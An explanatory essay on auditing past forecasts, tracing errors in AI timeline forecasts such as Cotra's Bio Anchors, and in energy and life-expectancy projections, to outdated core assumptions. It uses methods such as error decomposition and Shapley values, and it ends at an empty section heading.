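# Which outdated assumptions made past AI forecasts wrong, and how long they lasted

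## What does it mean to audit an AI forecast?

An AI forecast is a statement about what artificial intelligence will be able to do, or when it will reach some level of ability. Companies and governments plan with such forecasts, and in recent years many forecasters have had to change theirs by decades. One of the best known is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. It estimated when developers would have enough computing power to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that could raise the growth of the world economy from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. Two years later, *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* reported the result as roughly a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050, with even odds of an earlier or later date. By then Cotra's own median had moved to about 2040. In November 2026, *AI is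 dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reported that if the current speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year.

Readers of the Bio Anchors model also changed their views. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander judged that most of the model's premises were right but its forecast date was about twenty years too late. Auditing a forecast means examining its premises separately to find the one that made it wrong. Researchers have audited old energy and population forecasts this way for decades, and most of their terms also apply to AI forecasts.

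### What goes into a forecast

The encyclopedia article *Prediction and Forecasting, Economic* defines a forecast as a statement about an unknown and uncertain event, usually a future one. It must be possible, at least in principle, to check the statement, so a prediction too vague to ever be proved wrong doesn't count.

Many published forecasts are conditional projections, calculations of what follows if certain assumptions hold. *New economic projections through 1990* (Kutscher, 1981) set out three paths for the American economy for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, each with its own assumptions. The economy could have missed all three even if the arithmetic was correct. AI forecasts have conditions as well. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives dates on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. That condition is reasonable, since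 a slowdown would be poor evidence against the rest of the argument. But a condition can also prevent a forecast from ever being proved wrong, so an auditor should check it like any other assumption.

A core assumption is an input or premise that largely determines a forecast's result. In AI it is usually a growth rate (how fast spending on chips rises), a ceiling (how much usable text exists) or a required quantity (how much computing a human-level system needs). Some core assumptions go unstated. Anyone who extends a line on a graph, for example, assumes that past patterns will persist. In *Forecasting accuracy and the assumption of constancy*, Makridakis (1981) argued that statistical forecasting depends on this assumption, and that forecasters tend to forget it or leave it unsaid.

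A vintage is one dated edition of a forecast that is issued repeatedly. Kutscher was updating an edition from 1978–79. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, now aims to publish every quarter. Comparing vintages shows when a forecaster changed an assumption, but only if the milestone stays the same, and it often doesn't. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, had moved his median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November edition concentrates on a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which replaces the human researchers as well, so the dates in the two editions can't be compared directly. The November dates can be compared with Kokotajlo's forecast from August 2026,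 when he gave even odds of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029. By November he and his co-authors all thought it likely to arrive in 2027.

Even for a single version of a forecast, it can be unclear which number to audit. Cotra recalls a median of about 2050, Alexander works from 2053, and Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, summarises the same framework as roughly a 50% chance by 2055. These differences are small next to a twenty-year error, but they would matter in a more precise comparison.

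### The units

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁴ operations a second perform 10²³ FLOP in a million seconds (about twelve days). That is about what OpenAI needed to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020. Compute appeals to forecasters because they can measure it. The research group Epoch AI explains in its guide to Cotra's framework that treating compute as the key bottleneck lets forecasters use a concrete quantity in place of a much vaguer question about AI progress.

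Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a given score took 9 × 10²³ FLOP last year and takes 3 × 10²³ this year, algorithmic progress is a factor of three. Researchers often quote a halving time instead. A halving time of *h* months equals a yearly factor of 2^(12/*h*), so a halving time of six months gives a factor of 4, and sixteen months gives about 1.7.

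Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer with 4 times more compute and algorithms 3 times as efficient has 12 times more effective compute. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander uses Epoch AI's estimates that compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3.0, so effective compute grows by a factor of about 10.7 (the two inputs are rounded).

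Because these factors compound, a modest mistake in one of them can move a forecast date by years. Suppose some level of AI needs a million times more effective compute than developers have now. The wait in years is the logarithm of a million divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. At 12-fold growth, the wait is about five and a half years. A forecaster who gets compute right but puts algorithmic progress at 1.5-fold a year instead of 3-fold will expect 6-fold growth and a wait of nearly eight years.

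The remaining two units measure what AI can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. For example, a model that answers 300 of 400 exam questions correctly scores 75%. Scores can't exceed 100%, so once the best models get nearly everything right, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

A model's time horizon is the length of programming task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The model does better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones, and it may finish much sooner than the human. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports that METR, the evaluation group where she now works, had estimated a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The errors in these estimates can be large. For the next model, Opus 4.6, METR estimated about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval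 from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra noted in a later post on the blog.

### Which forecasts can one score?

A capability forecast predicts a score for a given date. For example, in January 2026 Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be less than about 15 hours. A timeline forecast predicts when AI will reach a stated level. That level can vary widely. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people may mean by "timelines", from the development of a system with particular abilities to the death of everyone alive.

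Anyone can score a capability forecast once its date has passed, and sometimes earlier. By March, Cotra already thought her forecast of 24 hours was too low. But scoring still depends on how the forecast is worded. She had also given AI about a 20% chance of writing a paper from scratch by the end of 2026 that was fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. She reports in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that by August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, with proof-checking software confirming the results. Several people replied that the agents still couldn't explain the work well enough to write the paper themselves. Cotra called the prediction ambiguous, though "beaten in spirit".

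Timeline forecasts are harder to audit. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that the field has too few resolved forecasts to test calibration, that is, whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. It does have many revised forecasts. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of published AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task. The median answer was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, the median was 2116.

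A revision shows that a forecaster changed their mind, but it doesn't show that the old forecast was wrong. Nothing has yet refuted Cotra's median of 2050 for a tenfold jump in economic growth. Even an arrival in 2030 wouldn't quite refute it, because Cotra's distribution gave some probability to early dates. But anyone can check the forecast's inputs now, without waiting for transformative AI, by comparing what Cotra assumed about the growth of compute and algorithms after 2020 with what happened.

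### Ascher's fifty years of forecasts

The case for starting an audit with a forecast's assumptions goes back to the political scientist William Ascher. His *Forecasting* (1978) examined fifty years of expert forecasts of national trends in population, economics, energy, transportation and technology. These forecasts directed billions of dollars and committed governments to long-term policies, yet nobody really knew how to judge their reliability. Ascher concluded that core assumptions matter more to accuracy than method does. A method works out the consequences of the assumptions, so a more sophisticated method won't fix a forecast whose assumptions are badly wrong.

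World population is a good example. In 1973 the United Nations forecast 6.49 billion people in 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.09 billion. That error of about 6% understates how far off the forecast was, because most of those people had already been born or would have been born whatever the forecasters assumed. The UN expected the population to grow by 3.2 billion from 1965 to 2000, but it grew by about 2.7 billion, 16% less. Much of the gap came from one assumption, which more careful accounting of births and deaths would not have corrected. UN demographers assumed that births per woman would fall from 4.7 to 3.3 over thirty years, but later estimates show a fall from 4.9 to 2.8.

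Ascher also coined the term "assumption drag" for the continued use of a core assumption after evidence has contradicted it. For example, a demographer who sees birth rates drop for two years running can't know whether the drop is temporary or the start of a trend. If it is a trend but is treated as temporary, errors accumulate until forecasters drop the old assumption. But a forecaster who treats every fluctuation as a trend will produce unstable forecasts, so some delay is prudent. The term applies once the evidence has become clear, and people can reasonably disagree about when that was.

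Ascher's distinction between assumptions and methods is debatable. By Makridakis's argument, choosing to extrapolate a trend assumes that the trend will hold, so some apparent failures of method are failures of assumption. I don't think this weakens the practical advice to check the inputs before rebuilding the model. Alexander's post-mortem on Cotra's forecast fits that advice well, since he thinks correcting a single input, algorithmic progress, would have brought the forecast very close to current views.

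### The two questions of an audit

An auditor first tries to find which assumption caused the error. The usual technique is error decomposition, in which the auditor replaces the assumed values with observed ones, one at a time, and measures how much of the error goes away.

One of Cotra's forecasting errors is simple enough to audit by hand. In December 2024 she predicted that the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, calculated as December's revenue times twelve, would grow from about $4.5 billion to about $17 billion by the end of 2025. It reached about $30.5 billion. The survey's organisers had supplied the $4.5 billion starting figure, but in her review on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says a friend who looked into it thought the true figure was nearer $6.4 billion. If the friend is right, applying her growth factor of about 3.8 to that figure gives roughly $24 billion.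 Slightly more than half of the $13.5 billion error would then come from the starting figure, and the rest from underestimating growth.

The other question is how long the assumption stayed in the forecast after the first public evidence against it appeared. If a contradicting measurement came out in March 2021 and the forecaster changed the number in September 2023, this persistence lag is thirty months. People may disagree about when the first evidence appeared.

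To measure how long an outdated assumption lasted, an auditor has to decide when forecasters had enough evidence to drop it. This was in dispute in November 2026, after an investigation inside Anthropic led METR to estimate that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland and colleagues shortened their timelines within days. They had reason to be surprised, because less than three months earlier even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they inferred from the report. Mowshowitz wrote that many of the updates looked like people "fixing their failure to update previously", since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for some time. The lag is a few days if measured from METR's report, but months if measured from the companies' own statements. Which starting date is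 right depends on how much weight a forecaster should have given to companies describing their own progress.

Both questions are easier to answer when forecasters write their assumptions down, as Cotra and Tom Davidson did. Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. Surveys are harder to audit because respondents give a date but seldom their reasoning. Other forecasters have projected the inputs to AI progress, such as how long companies can keep multiplying their training compute or when the supply of written text will run out. The table lists the main forecasts of AI's abilities and arrival discussed so far.

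| Year | Forecaster | What they forecast | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Cotra | Enough compute to train transformative AI; median about 2050 | Compute is the key bottleneck, and biology is a guide to how much AI needs |
| 2023 | Davidson, as described on Astral Codex Ten | Human-level AI; median 2043 | As in Cotra's model, with AI also speeding up AI research |
| 2023 | Experts in the Grace survey, cited by Sarma and colleagues | Machines that outperform humans at every task; median 2047 | No shared assumption |
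| 2024 | Cotra, on Planned Obsolescence | Benchmark scores and AI revenue at the end of 2025 | For revenue: a little under fourfold growth from the reported baseline |
| 2026 (January) | Cotra, on Planned Obsolescence | A 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 | Time horizons keep doubling at the past rate or slightly faster |
| 2026 (several vintages) | AI Futures Project | Dates for an Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher | How much AI speeds up AI research, with no deliberate slowdown |

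## How do energy researchers trace a forecast error to an assumption?

Energy forecasts suit this kind of audit because many of their target dates have passed. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, has published long-range projections in its *Annual Energy Outlook* since the 1982 edition. Both the agency and outside researchers have compared past projections with what happened.

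### Replacing one input at a time

EIA's *NEMS Forecast Evaluation Methodology* (2006), a working paper on the agency's National Energy Modeling System, describes the basic procedure. An auditor starts with the forecast as published, including any assumptions that now look unreasonable, then collects observed values that use the same units and definitions. Prices have to be in the same year's dollars, and observed totals compared with a 1993 forecast for "OECD countries" have to exclude South Korea and Poland, which joined later.

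The auditor then replaces one input with its observed value, leaves the others unchanged, and reruns the model. The change in the result is that input's contribution to the error. After doing this for each input, the auditor replaces them all at once. Any remaining error must come from the model's equations or from events outside the model.

The working paper tries this on crude oil. In the 1998 edition, EIA projected that the United States would produce 12.3 quadrillion British thermal units of crude oil in 2005. The actual figure was 10.8, so the projection was 13.7% too high. Production in the previous year, which EIA had also put too high, accounted for 8.8 percentage points of the error, and Hurricane Katrina for 5.9. EIA had also expected oil at about $20 a barrel, when the actual price, in the same dollars, was about $41. Correcting the price would have made the projection 1.2 points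 worse, because higher prices encourage production. These three factors left 0.2 points unexplained.

An input can be badly wrong and still add little to the forecast error, because its contribution also depends on how strongly the result responds to it. The example is rather shallow, though, because it blames the 2005 error on a 2004 figure that was already too high without explaining why that figure was too high. According to the working paper itself, a better version would include oil reserves, and the equation ignores the slow effect of prices on the development of new fields.

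That equation has two inputs and stands in for EIA's full model. Lady (2010) explains in *Evaluating long term forecasts* that a stand-in is necessary because re-running the original would mean keeping its software and hardware working for years or decades, which in general nobody does. Lady instead proposes running the model many times, changing important assumptions singly and in combination, and fitting simple equations to the results. Once the real values are known, the auditor puts them into the equations. Compute-based models of AI timelines are usually small enough to re-run in full, if the author has published them.

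### Why the order matters

If researchers replace each input separately, the contributions may not add up to the error. Suppose a forecaster calculates energy demand as GDP times energy intensity, the energy used per unit of GDP. The forecaster expects a GDP of $12 trillion and an intensity of 10 exajoules per trillion dollars (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), and so predicts demand of 120 exajoules. GDP turns out to be $10 trillion and intensity 8, so actual demand is 80 exajoules and the error is 40. Correcting GDP alone removes 20 exajoules of error and correcting intensity alone removes 24, for a total of 44.

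The auditor can make the numbers add up by correcting one input, then correcting the other while keeping the first correction. But the answer then depends on which input the auditor corrects first.

| Order of replacement | Error due to GDP (exajoules) | Error due to intensity (exajoules) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, then intensity | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Intensity, then GDP | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Average of both orders | 18 | 22 | 40 |

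The auditor attributes four exajoules of the error to whichever input they correct first. This amount is the excess GDP of $2 trillion multiplied by the excess energy intensity of 2 exajoules per trillion dollars, so it would be zero if either input had been right.

Averaging over all possible orders splits the overlap evenly. The result is called the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised it in 1953 to divide a coalition's gains among its members. When two inputs are multiplied together, each input's share is its own error times the average of the other input's forecast and actual values. Here GDP's share is 2 × 9 = 18, and intensity's is 2 × 11 = 22. The number of orders grows quickly with more inputs, from 6 for three inputs to more than 3.6 million for ten. But the auditor only has to run the model once for each combination of old and new values, which is 1,024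 runs for ten inputs.

When a forecast is a pure product, logarithms are a quicker way to divide the error among its factors. The forecast was 1.5 times too high because GDP was 1.2 times too high and intensity 1.25 times. The logarithms of 1.2 and 1.25 add up to the logarithm of 1.5, so GDP accounts for 45% of the error and intensity for 55%, regardless of order. These are almost exactly the Shapley shares. The same method works for effective compute, which is also a product.

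The Shapley value divides a forecast error among the inputs, but it can't show that one input influenced another. For example, if a weak economy leaves factories running old, inefficient machines, some of the error in intensity comes from the error in GDP. The calculation will still count it under intensity.

### Forecasts for the year 2000

*What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) examines long-term forecasts of American energy use in 2000. Actual use was about 105 exajoules, at the bottom of the range in a Department of Energy review of dozens of forecasts from the 1970s. Almost every forecaster had considered a figure that low implausible. One exception was the energy-efficiency advocate Amory Lovins, whose scenario the review left out.

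The last official US forecast before the 1973 oil embargo put the country's energy use in 2000 at 201 exajoules. Dupree and West, who made the forecast, assumed growth of 3.6% a year, close to the rate of the previous two decades. Energy use had risen in step with GDP for so long that forecasters treated the link as fixed. But the oil shocks of the 1970s pushed Americans to use energy more efficiently, and the two no longer rose together. By 1975 Dupree had lowered the forecast to 172 exajoules, which was still more than 65% too high.

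In the terms of the worked example, these forecasters got intensity wrong. Some also got GDP wrong, since economic growth slowed after 1973. Craig and colleagues don't divide the error between the two, so their emphasis on efficiency is a historical judgement, not a measurement. A 1979 forecast by Hudson and Jorgenson supports that judgement. Its oil and electricity prices for 2000 were about right, but its figure for energy use, 168 exajoules, was more than 60% too high. Correcting the prices would have removed almost none of that error. Other researchers found that 1980 models of this type gave the right total only with energy prices several times higher than the real ones. They blamed the models' treatment of technology, which couldn't improve in response to events inside the model. An auditor who tests only the listed inputs will miss an assumption like that because it is part of the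 equations.

Partly for this reason, Craig and colleagues' first recommendation is that forecasters document every assumption in a form that others can evaluate, reproduce and use, so that any competent analyst could recreate the forecast from the documentation. They prefer simple models because outsiders can check them more easily, and they found no evidence that complex ones forecast any better. As an example, they cite a study at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria that took years and cost millions of dollars. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar, reproduced its results almost exactly using some of its key assumptions and a hand calculator.

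### GDP as the leading source of error

In *Why did the historical energy forecasting succeed or fail?* (2016), Liao, Cai and colleagues studied the *World Energy Outlook* of the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose forecasting model they call a "black box". They couldn't rerun it with different inputs, so they used regression. They took demand projections for 2000 and 2010 from editions published between 1993 and 2004, covering several fuels and a dozen or so countries and regions. Then they tested whether errors in demand were associated with errors in GDP, population and the oil price.

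Wrong GDP assumptions were the leading source of error. Overestimating annual GDP growth by one percentage point was associated with overestimating growth in energy demand by about 0.64 points. Overestimating the oil price was associated with underestimating demand, as expected, and errors in population had no clear effect. The largest error was for China, where the 2004 edition underestimated growth in energy supply up to 2010 by 5.7 percentage points a year, after underestimating how fast the economy would grow.

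Errors in GDP are the leading factor, but they explain only 13% of the variation in the demand errors, and all the variables together explain about 20%. Liao and colleagues attribute the other 80% to the structure and parameters of the IEA's model, but a regression can't confirm that.

Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues examined forecasts that twelve electric utilities in the western United States made in the mid-2000s. Most had overestimated the growth of demand, and a key reason was that they had expected too much economic growth. But correcting for GDP doesn't always remove the error. Fischer, Herrnstadt and Morgenstern (2008), in *Understanding Errors in EIA Projections of Energy Demand*, adjusted 22 years of EIA projections for errors in GDP, oil prices and the weather. The projections for the first five years still underestimated total demand by an average of 2% a year, and for some combinations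 of fuel and sector the bias reached 7%. Fischer and colleagues suspected that the model itself had undetected biases.

### Compensating errors

Errors in two inputs can also cancel out. If the forecaster in the worked example had expected a GDP of $12 trillion and an intensity of 8, while the real values were $10 trillion and 9.6, forecast and actual demand would both have been 96 exajoules. An error decomposition would assign an error of +17.6 exajoules to GDP and −17.6 to intensity. Correcting only the GDP figure would have lowered the forecast to 80 exajoules, 17% below actual demand.

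EIA's projections also contained errors that offset each other. O'Neill and Desai (2003), in *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption*, found that projections made since 1982 missed total energy consumption by only about 4% on average 10 to 13 years ahead. At ten years or more, however, the GDP projections were more than 15% too high and the energy intensity projections were more than 15% too low, so correcting GDP alone would have made the energy projections less accurate.

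This could just be a result of the arithmetic. Intensity is energy use divided by GDP, so if the energy figure is right and GDP is too high, intensity will be too low. O'Neill and Desai accept that explanation for errors in the starting figures, where EIA's estimates of GDP were too low and intensity was therefore too high. They reject it for the long-run trends because EIA's model uses GDP to calculate energy demand, so overestimating GDP should have raised demand as well. Something else in the model must have been holding demand down, perhaps energy prices that were too high or assumptions about efficiency that were too optimistic.

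Errors in different sectors can also cancel out. Winebrake and Sakva (2006), in *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts*, found an average error of just 0.1% in EIA's five-year forecasts of total energy use, but the forecasts for industry were on average 5.9% too high and those for transport 4.5% too low. The 0.1% also understates the typical error, because forecasts that were too high in some editions offset those that were too low in others. O'Neill and Desai, who measured the size of errors regardless of direction, put the typical error in five-year forecasts at about 2%.

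In *Annual Energy Outlook Forecast Evaluation*, a review of EIA's own record, Holte and Reiser describe an extreme case of errors offsetting each other. The 1982 *Annual Energy Outlook* projected that Americans would use 16.99 million barrels of oil a day in 1990, which was exactly right. But it put transport 2.5 million barrels a day too low, and electricity generation 1.2 million, industry 1.0 million, and homes and businesses about 0.6 million too high (the published figures don't quite cancel). Holte and Reiser trace the transport error to oil prices. EIA expected much higher prices, so it assumed that people would buy more efficient vehicles and drive less.

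A forecast whose total is right by luck also tends not to stay right. Craig and colleagues describe a study from 1963 that correctly predicted American energy use in 1980. Its growth rate was too low for the 1960s and too high for the 1970s, and the two errors cancelled out by 1980. Someone scoring the study that year would have had good reason to trust it, but its medium projection for 2000 was 141 exajoules, more than a third too high.

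### EIA's own record

EIA regularly publishes a comparison of its old projections with the outcomes. The latest, *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (March 2026), goes back to the 2005 edition of the Outlook. Earlier retrospectives focused on the Reference case, the agency's baseline projection, and tabulated its average percentage errors. The new one plots the Reference case and alternative cases against the outcomes and puts most of the numbers in a separate data file.

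Total energy consumption stayed roughly flat from the mid-2000s, but EIA repeatedly projected growth. It also overestimated coal use, coal and natural gas prices, and net imports of oil and gas. It underestimated oil and gas production, and wind and solar generation. Its projections of nuclear power and electricity prices were fairly close.

EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) is the best source on the size of the errors, and it covers outcomes up to 2021. The table gives the average error regardless of sign, and the share of projections that were too high. The figures for electricity generation start with the 2007 edition.

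| Series | Average error | Projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy consumption | 9.2% | 81.3% |
| Energy intensity | 11.7% | 96.2% |
| Coal consumption | 36.0% | 79.8% |
| Crude oil production | 19.4% | 31.6% |
| Natural gas production | 11.3% | 39.4% |
| Natural gas price for power plants (constant dollars) | 46.9% | 57.8% |
| Electricity from coal | 48.8% | 97.8% |
| Electricity from natural gas | 19.8% | 8.1% |
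| Electricity from wind | 29.4% | 16.2% |
| Electricity from solar | 46.2% | 19.9% |
| Electricity from nuclear | 3.9% | 63.2% |

Percentages can mislead when the actual value is small. The errors for coal and solar power are about equal as percentages, but the coal error averaged 513 billion kilowatt-hours and the solar error 38 billion. The average error for net petroleum imports was 487.5%, largely because actual net imports fell close to zero before the country became a net exporter in late 2019. The averages also combine projections for the next year with projections for twenty years ahead, a practice that O'Neill and Desai had criticised in the agency's earlier reviews.

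Neither retrospective estimates how much each cause contributed to a forecast error. EIA only lists the likely causes of each error, which makes its main defence hard to check.

### "Not a set of predictions"

The defence is that the projections were never predictions. The Reference case assumes that laws and regulations stay as they are and that temporary measures, such as tax credits for wind and solar power, expire on schedule. Holte and Reiser wrote that this assumption "virtually guarantees" errors, because energy law changes all the time. EIA's administrator describes the *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) in its foreword as a tool for analysing alternative futures and "not a set of predictions". It has ten cases and a "Counterfactual Baseline".

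EIA has a good reason to assume that current laws won't change. Congress and government departments ask it what a proposed law would change, and it can't answer if its baseline already includes a guess about future laws. Congress extended the tax credits several times, which made the projections for wind and solar power too low, but that part of the error is little evidence of the model's quality. The defence is weaker for anyone who needs a best guess, and Holte and Reiser acknowledged that many users read the projections as forecasts.

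An auditor can test the defence by rerunning the model with the laws that Congress actually passed. The defence covers only the error that disappears. EIA hasn't published such a test, but its explanations suggest that a good deal of the error would remain.

Natural gas is the clearest case. From about 2008, drillers became much more productive at extracting gas from shale by using longer horizontal wells and better hydraulic fracturing. This was a change in technology, not in the law. In some years production exceeded even the projections in EIA's High Oil and Gas Supply case, which assumed faster development of the resource. Cheap gas then displaced coal in power plants, so the same change in technology explains part of the error in the coal projections. New environmental rules also closed coal plants, mainly in the 2020s, and the defence does cover those closures.

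EIA attributes its overestimate of demand partly to new efficiency standards, but also to slow growth after the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic, and a shift towards less energy-intensive business. It would be harsh to blame a forecaster for missing a pandemic, but that error didn't come from assuming that current law would continue. For wind and solar power, costs fell faster than EIA assumed while Congress kept extending the tax credits, and nobody can say which mattered more without separating the two effects. The IEA's projections of solar power raise a similar problem.

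The older projections also count against the defence. EIA says that new laws usually reduce energy intensity, so a forecast that leaves them out should tend to overestimate intensity. That fits the 2022 figures, where 96% of the intensity projections were too high. But O'Neill and Desai found that the long-range projections from the 1980s and early 1990s underestimated intensity, even though EIA was already assuming current law. Some other source of error must have lowered those projections by more than the missing laws raised them.

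By the same test, if the AI Futures Project wrongly estimated how fast algorithms had been improving, its assumption of no deliberate slowdown wouldn't excuse the error.

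## How can one tell that an assumption outlived the evidence for it?

An error decomposition can show that an assumption was wrong, but the assumption may still have been reasonable when the forecaster made it. To find assumption drag, an auditor also has to show that the evidence was already against it by then. This is difficult when a new figure could be either noise or the start of a trend. Nico Keilman, a demographer at the University of Oslo, points out that forecasters can mistake either one for the other.

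For decades, forecasts of life expectancy lagged behind its actual rise. In 14 European countries, forecasts for ten years ahead tended to be 1.0 to 1.3 years too low, and forecasts for twenty years ahead 3.2 to 3.4 years too low. Life expectancy in developed countries has risen by about one to two years per decade, so forecasters missed at least half of the improvement.

Keilman, in *Increasing (but insufficient?) optimism about future life expectancy*, traces the error to the 1950s and early 1960s, when life expectancy rose slowly, especially for men, and fell in some countries. Forecasters relied heavily on this experience and expected little further improvement. Then deaths from heart disease and cancer fell. Forecasters seem to have first mistaken a temporary slowdown for a lasting one and then doubted the recovery.

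In 1993 Statistics Norway forecast that men's life expectancy would reach 79 in 2050. By 2018 its forecast for 2050 was 87, and it had raised the forecast in almost every revision in between. That pattern was a warning sign, because if forecasters are using all the available evidence, the next revision should be about as likely to go down as up.

### Solar power in the World Energy Outlook

Comparing successive editions of a forecast also shows what forecasters leave unchanged. Jonathan Koomey, a co-author of the study of energy forecasts for 2000, describes a well-known example in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, using a graph by his colleague Auke Hoekstra. Each year, the IEA updated its *World Energy Outlook* with the latest figure for new solar installations. In its main scenario, installations then continued at about that rate for decades. By the next edition, installations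 had grown, so the IEA raised the starting point and drew another nearly flat line.

If a forecast projects constant annual solar installations, total capacity still grows. But the forecast implies that the rapid growth in annual installations will stop as soon as the projection begins.

Editions of the IEA's World Energy Outlook from 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would add 1–5 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2015, according to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017) on Unearthed, a news site run by Greenpeace. The world added 50 GW. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland later compared every Outlook from 1993 to 2022 with the outcomes, and summarise the results in *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (pv magazine, 2025). The IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely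 accurate, but those of solar power were far too low. They note that even the 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions has solar installations peaking at 657 GW a year, in 2040. The world installed 593 GW in 2024.

| Edition of the Outlook | Projected solar additions | Actual additions |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2010 | 1–5 GW in 2015 | 50 GW in 2015 |
| 2022, main scenario | About 255 GW a year in the 2030s | 593 GW in 2024 |
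| 2022, net-zero scenario | Peak of 657 GW in 2040 | 593 GW in 2024 |
| 2025, Current Policies Scenario | About 540 GW a year to 2035 (power sector only) | 605 GW in 2025 |

The IEA replies that these are policy scenarios. Its *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, from the 2025 edition, describes them as "multiple scenarios, none of which is a forecast". The EIA defends its projections in much the same way. The test is again how much of the error new policies can explain, and they explain some of it. *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017) notes that policies such as Germany's feed-in tariff, which guaranteed a price for solar power, drove installations up much faster than expected.

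But the IEA's main scenario at the time already assumed that governments would renew their policies as they expired. Koomey asks why renewing those policies would not keep growth going if they had caused it in the past. Hoekstra makes a similar objection in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020). Blaming policy for the whole error implies that governments introduced large unplanned subsidies every year, and often they didn't.

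The flat line is also hard to reconcile with falling costs. Creutzig estimates that the cost of solar modules fell by about 23% each time installed capacity doubled. If the world has 500 GW and adds 100 GW a year for twenty years, capacity doubles about 2.3 times, which would cut the cost by roughly 45%. For the projection to hold, buyers would have to install no more panels a year despite that drop.

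The defence doesn't apply to the IEA's separate five-year forecasts of renewable energy, which had the same flaw. *How have the IEA's renewable forecasts changed?* (Evans, 2016) compared four editions. The world added a record 153 GW of renewable capacity in 2015, but the 2016 edition forecast 148 GW for 2016 and a decline to 131 GW by 2018. The IEA had raised its five-year total by 13% from the previous edition, yet it still expected annual additions to stop growing immediately. It also published an "accelerated case" in which the total was 29% higher.

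The IEA revised some assumptions faster than others. *Hits and Misses* (Pielke, 2025) points out that the IEA's 2006–2008 editions projected a massive increase in coal power, and that by 2010 the agency had cut the projection substantially. An auditor therefore has to measure the delay for each assumption separately.

The flat line may also be right eventually, since the growth of a new technology often levels off as it spreads. The IEA's latest forecast is for 3,600 GW of new solar capacity from 2026 to 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That is about 600 GW a year, almost the same as the 605 GW added in 2025 (pv magazine, 2026, *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025*). Lopez and colleagues expected the market to reach 1,000 GW a year by 2030. The IEA's bad record on solar is a reason to doubt its forecast, but *Global Renewable Electric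 Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* (Industrial Info Resources) is some evidence for it.

### Limits to life expectancy

A ceiling is easier to test than a growth rate because one reliable observation above it refutes it. *Broken limits to life expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) compared published limits to human life expectancy with women's life expectancy in whichever country had the highest. For each limit, an auditor can count the years from its publication until that record passed it.

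Proposed limits on life expectancy lasted no more than about five years on average, according to Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy* (2020). One limit was wrong from the start. In 1928 Louis Dublin put the maximum below 65, when life expectancy for women in New Zealand was already above his limit.

The record rose by about three months a year in the twentieth century, or 1.25 years in five. So a typical limit was probably only a year or so above the record when it was proposed, and proposing it amounted to predicting that progress was about to stop. When the record passed one limit, other people proposed a higher one, so the belief in a nearby limit lasted much longer than any particular limit did.

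Official forecasters kept that belief until the 1990s. Keilman lists the last forecast in which each of several statistical agencies assumed a ceiling.

| Country | Last forecast with a ceiling | No further improvement after |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1990 | 2015 |
| Norway | 1990 | 2010 |
| Sweden | 1994 | 2025 |
| Netherlands | 1995 | 2010 |
| Denmark | 1997 | 2012 |

The agencies then began to extrapolate a steadier rise, though Keilman thinks the rise they projected was still too slow. In 2018 he noted that extending Norway's past revisions in a straight line would give men a life expectancy of 97 in 2050. He expected the true figure to be closer to 97 than to the official forecast of 87.

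### When extrapolation goes stale

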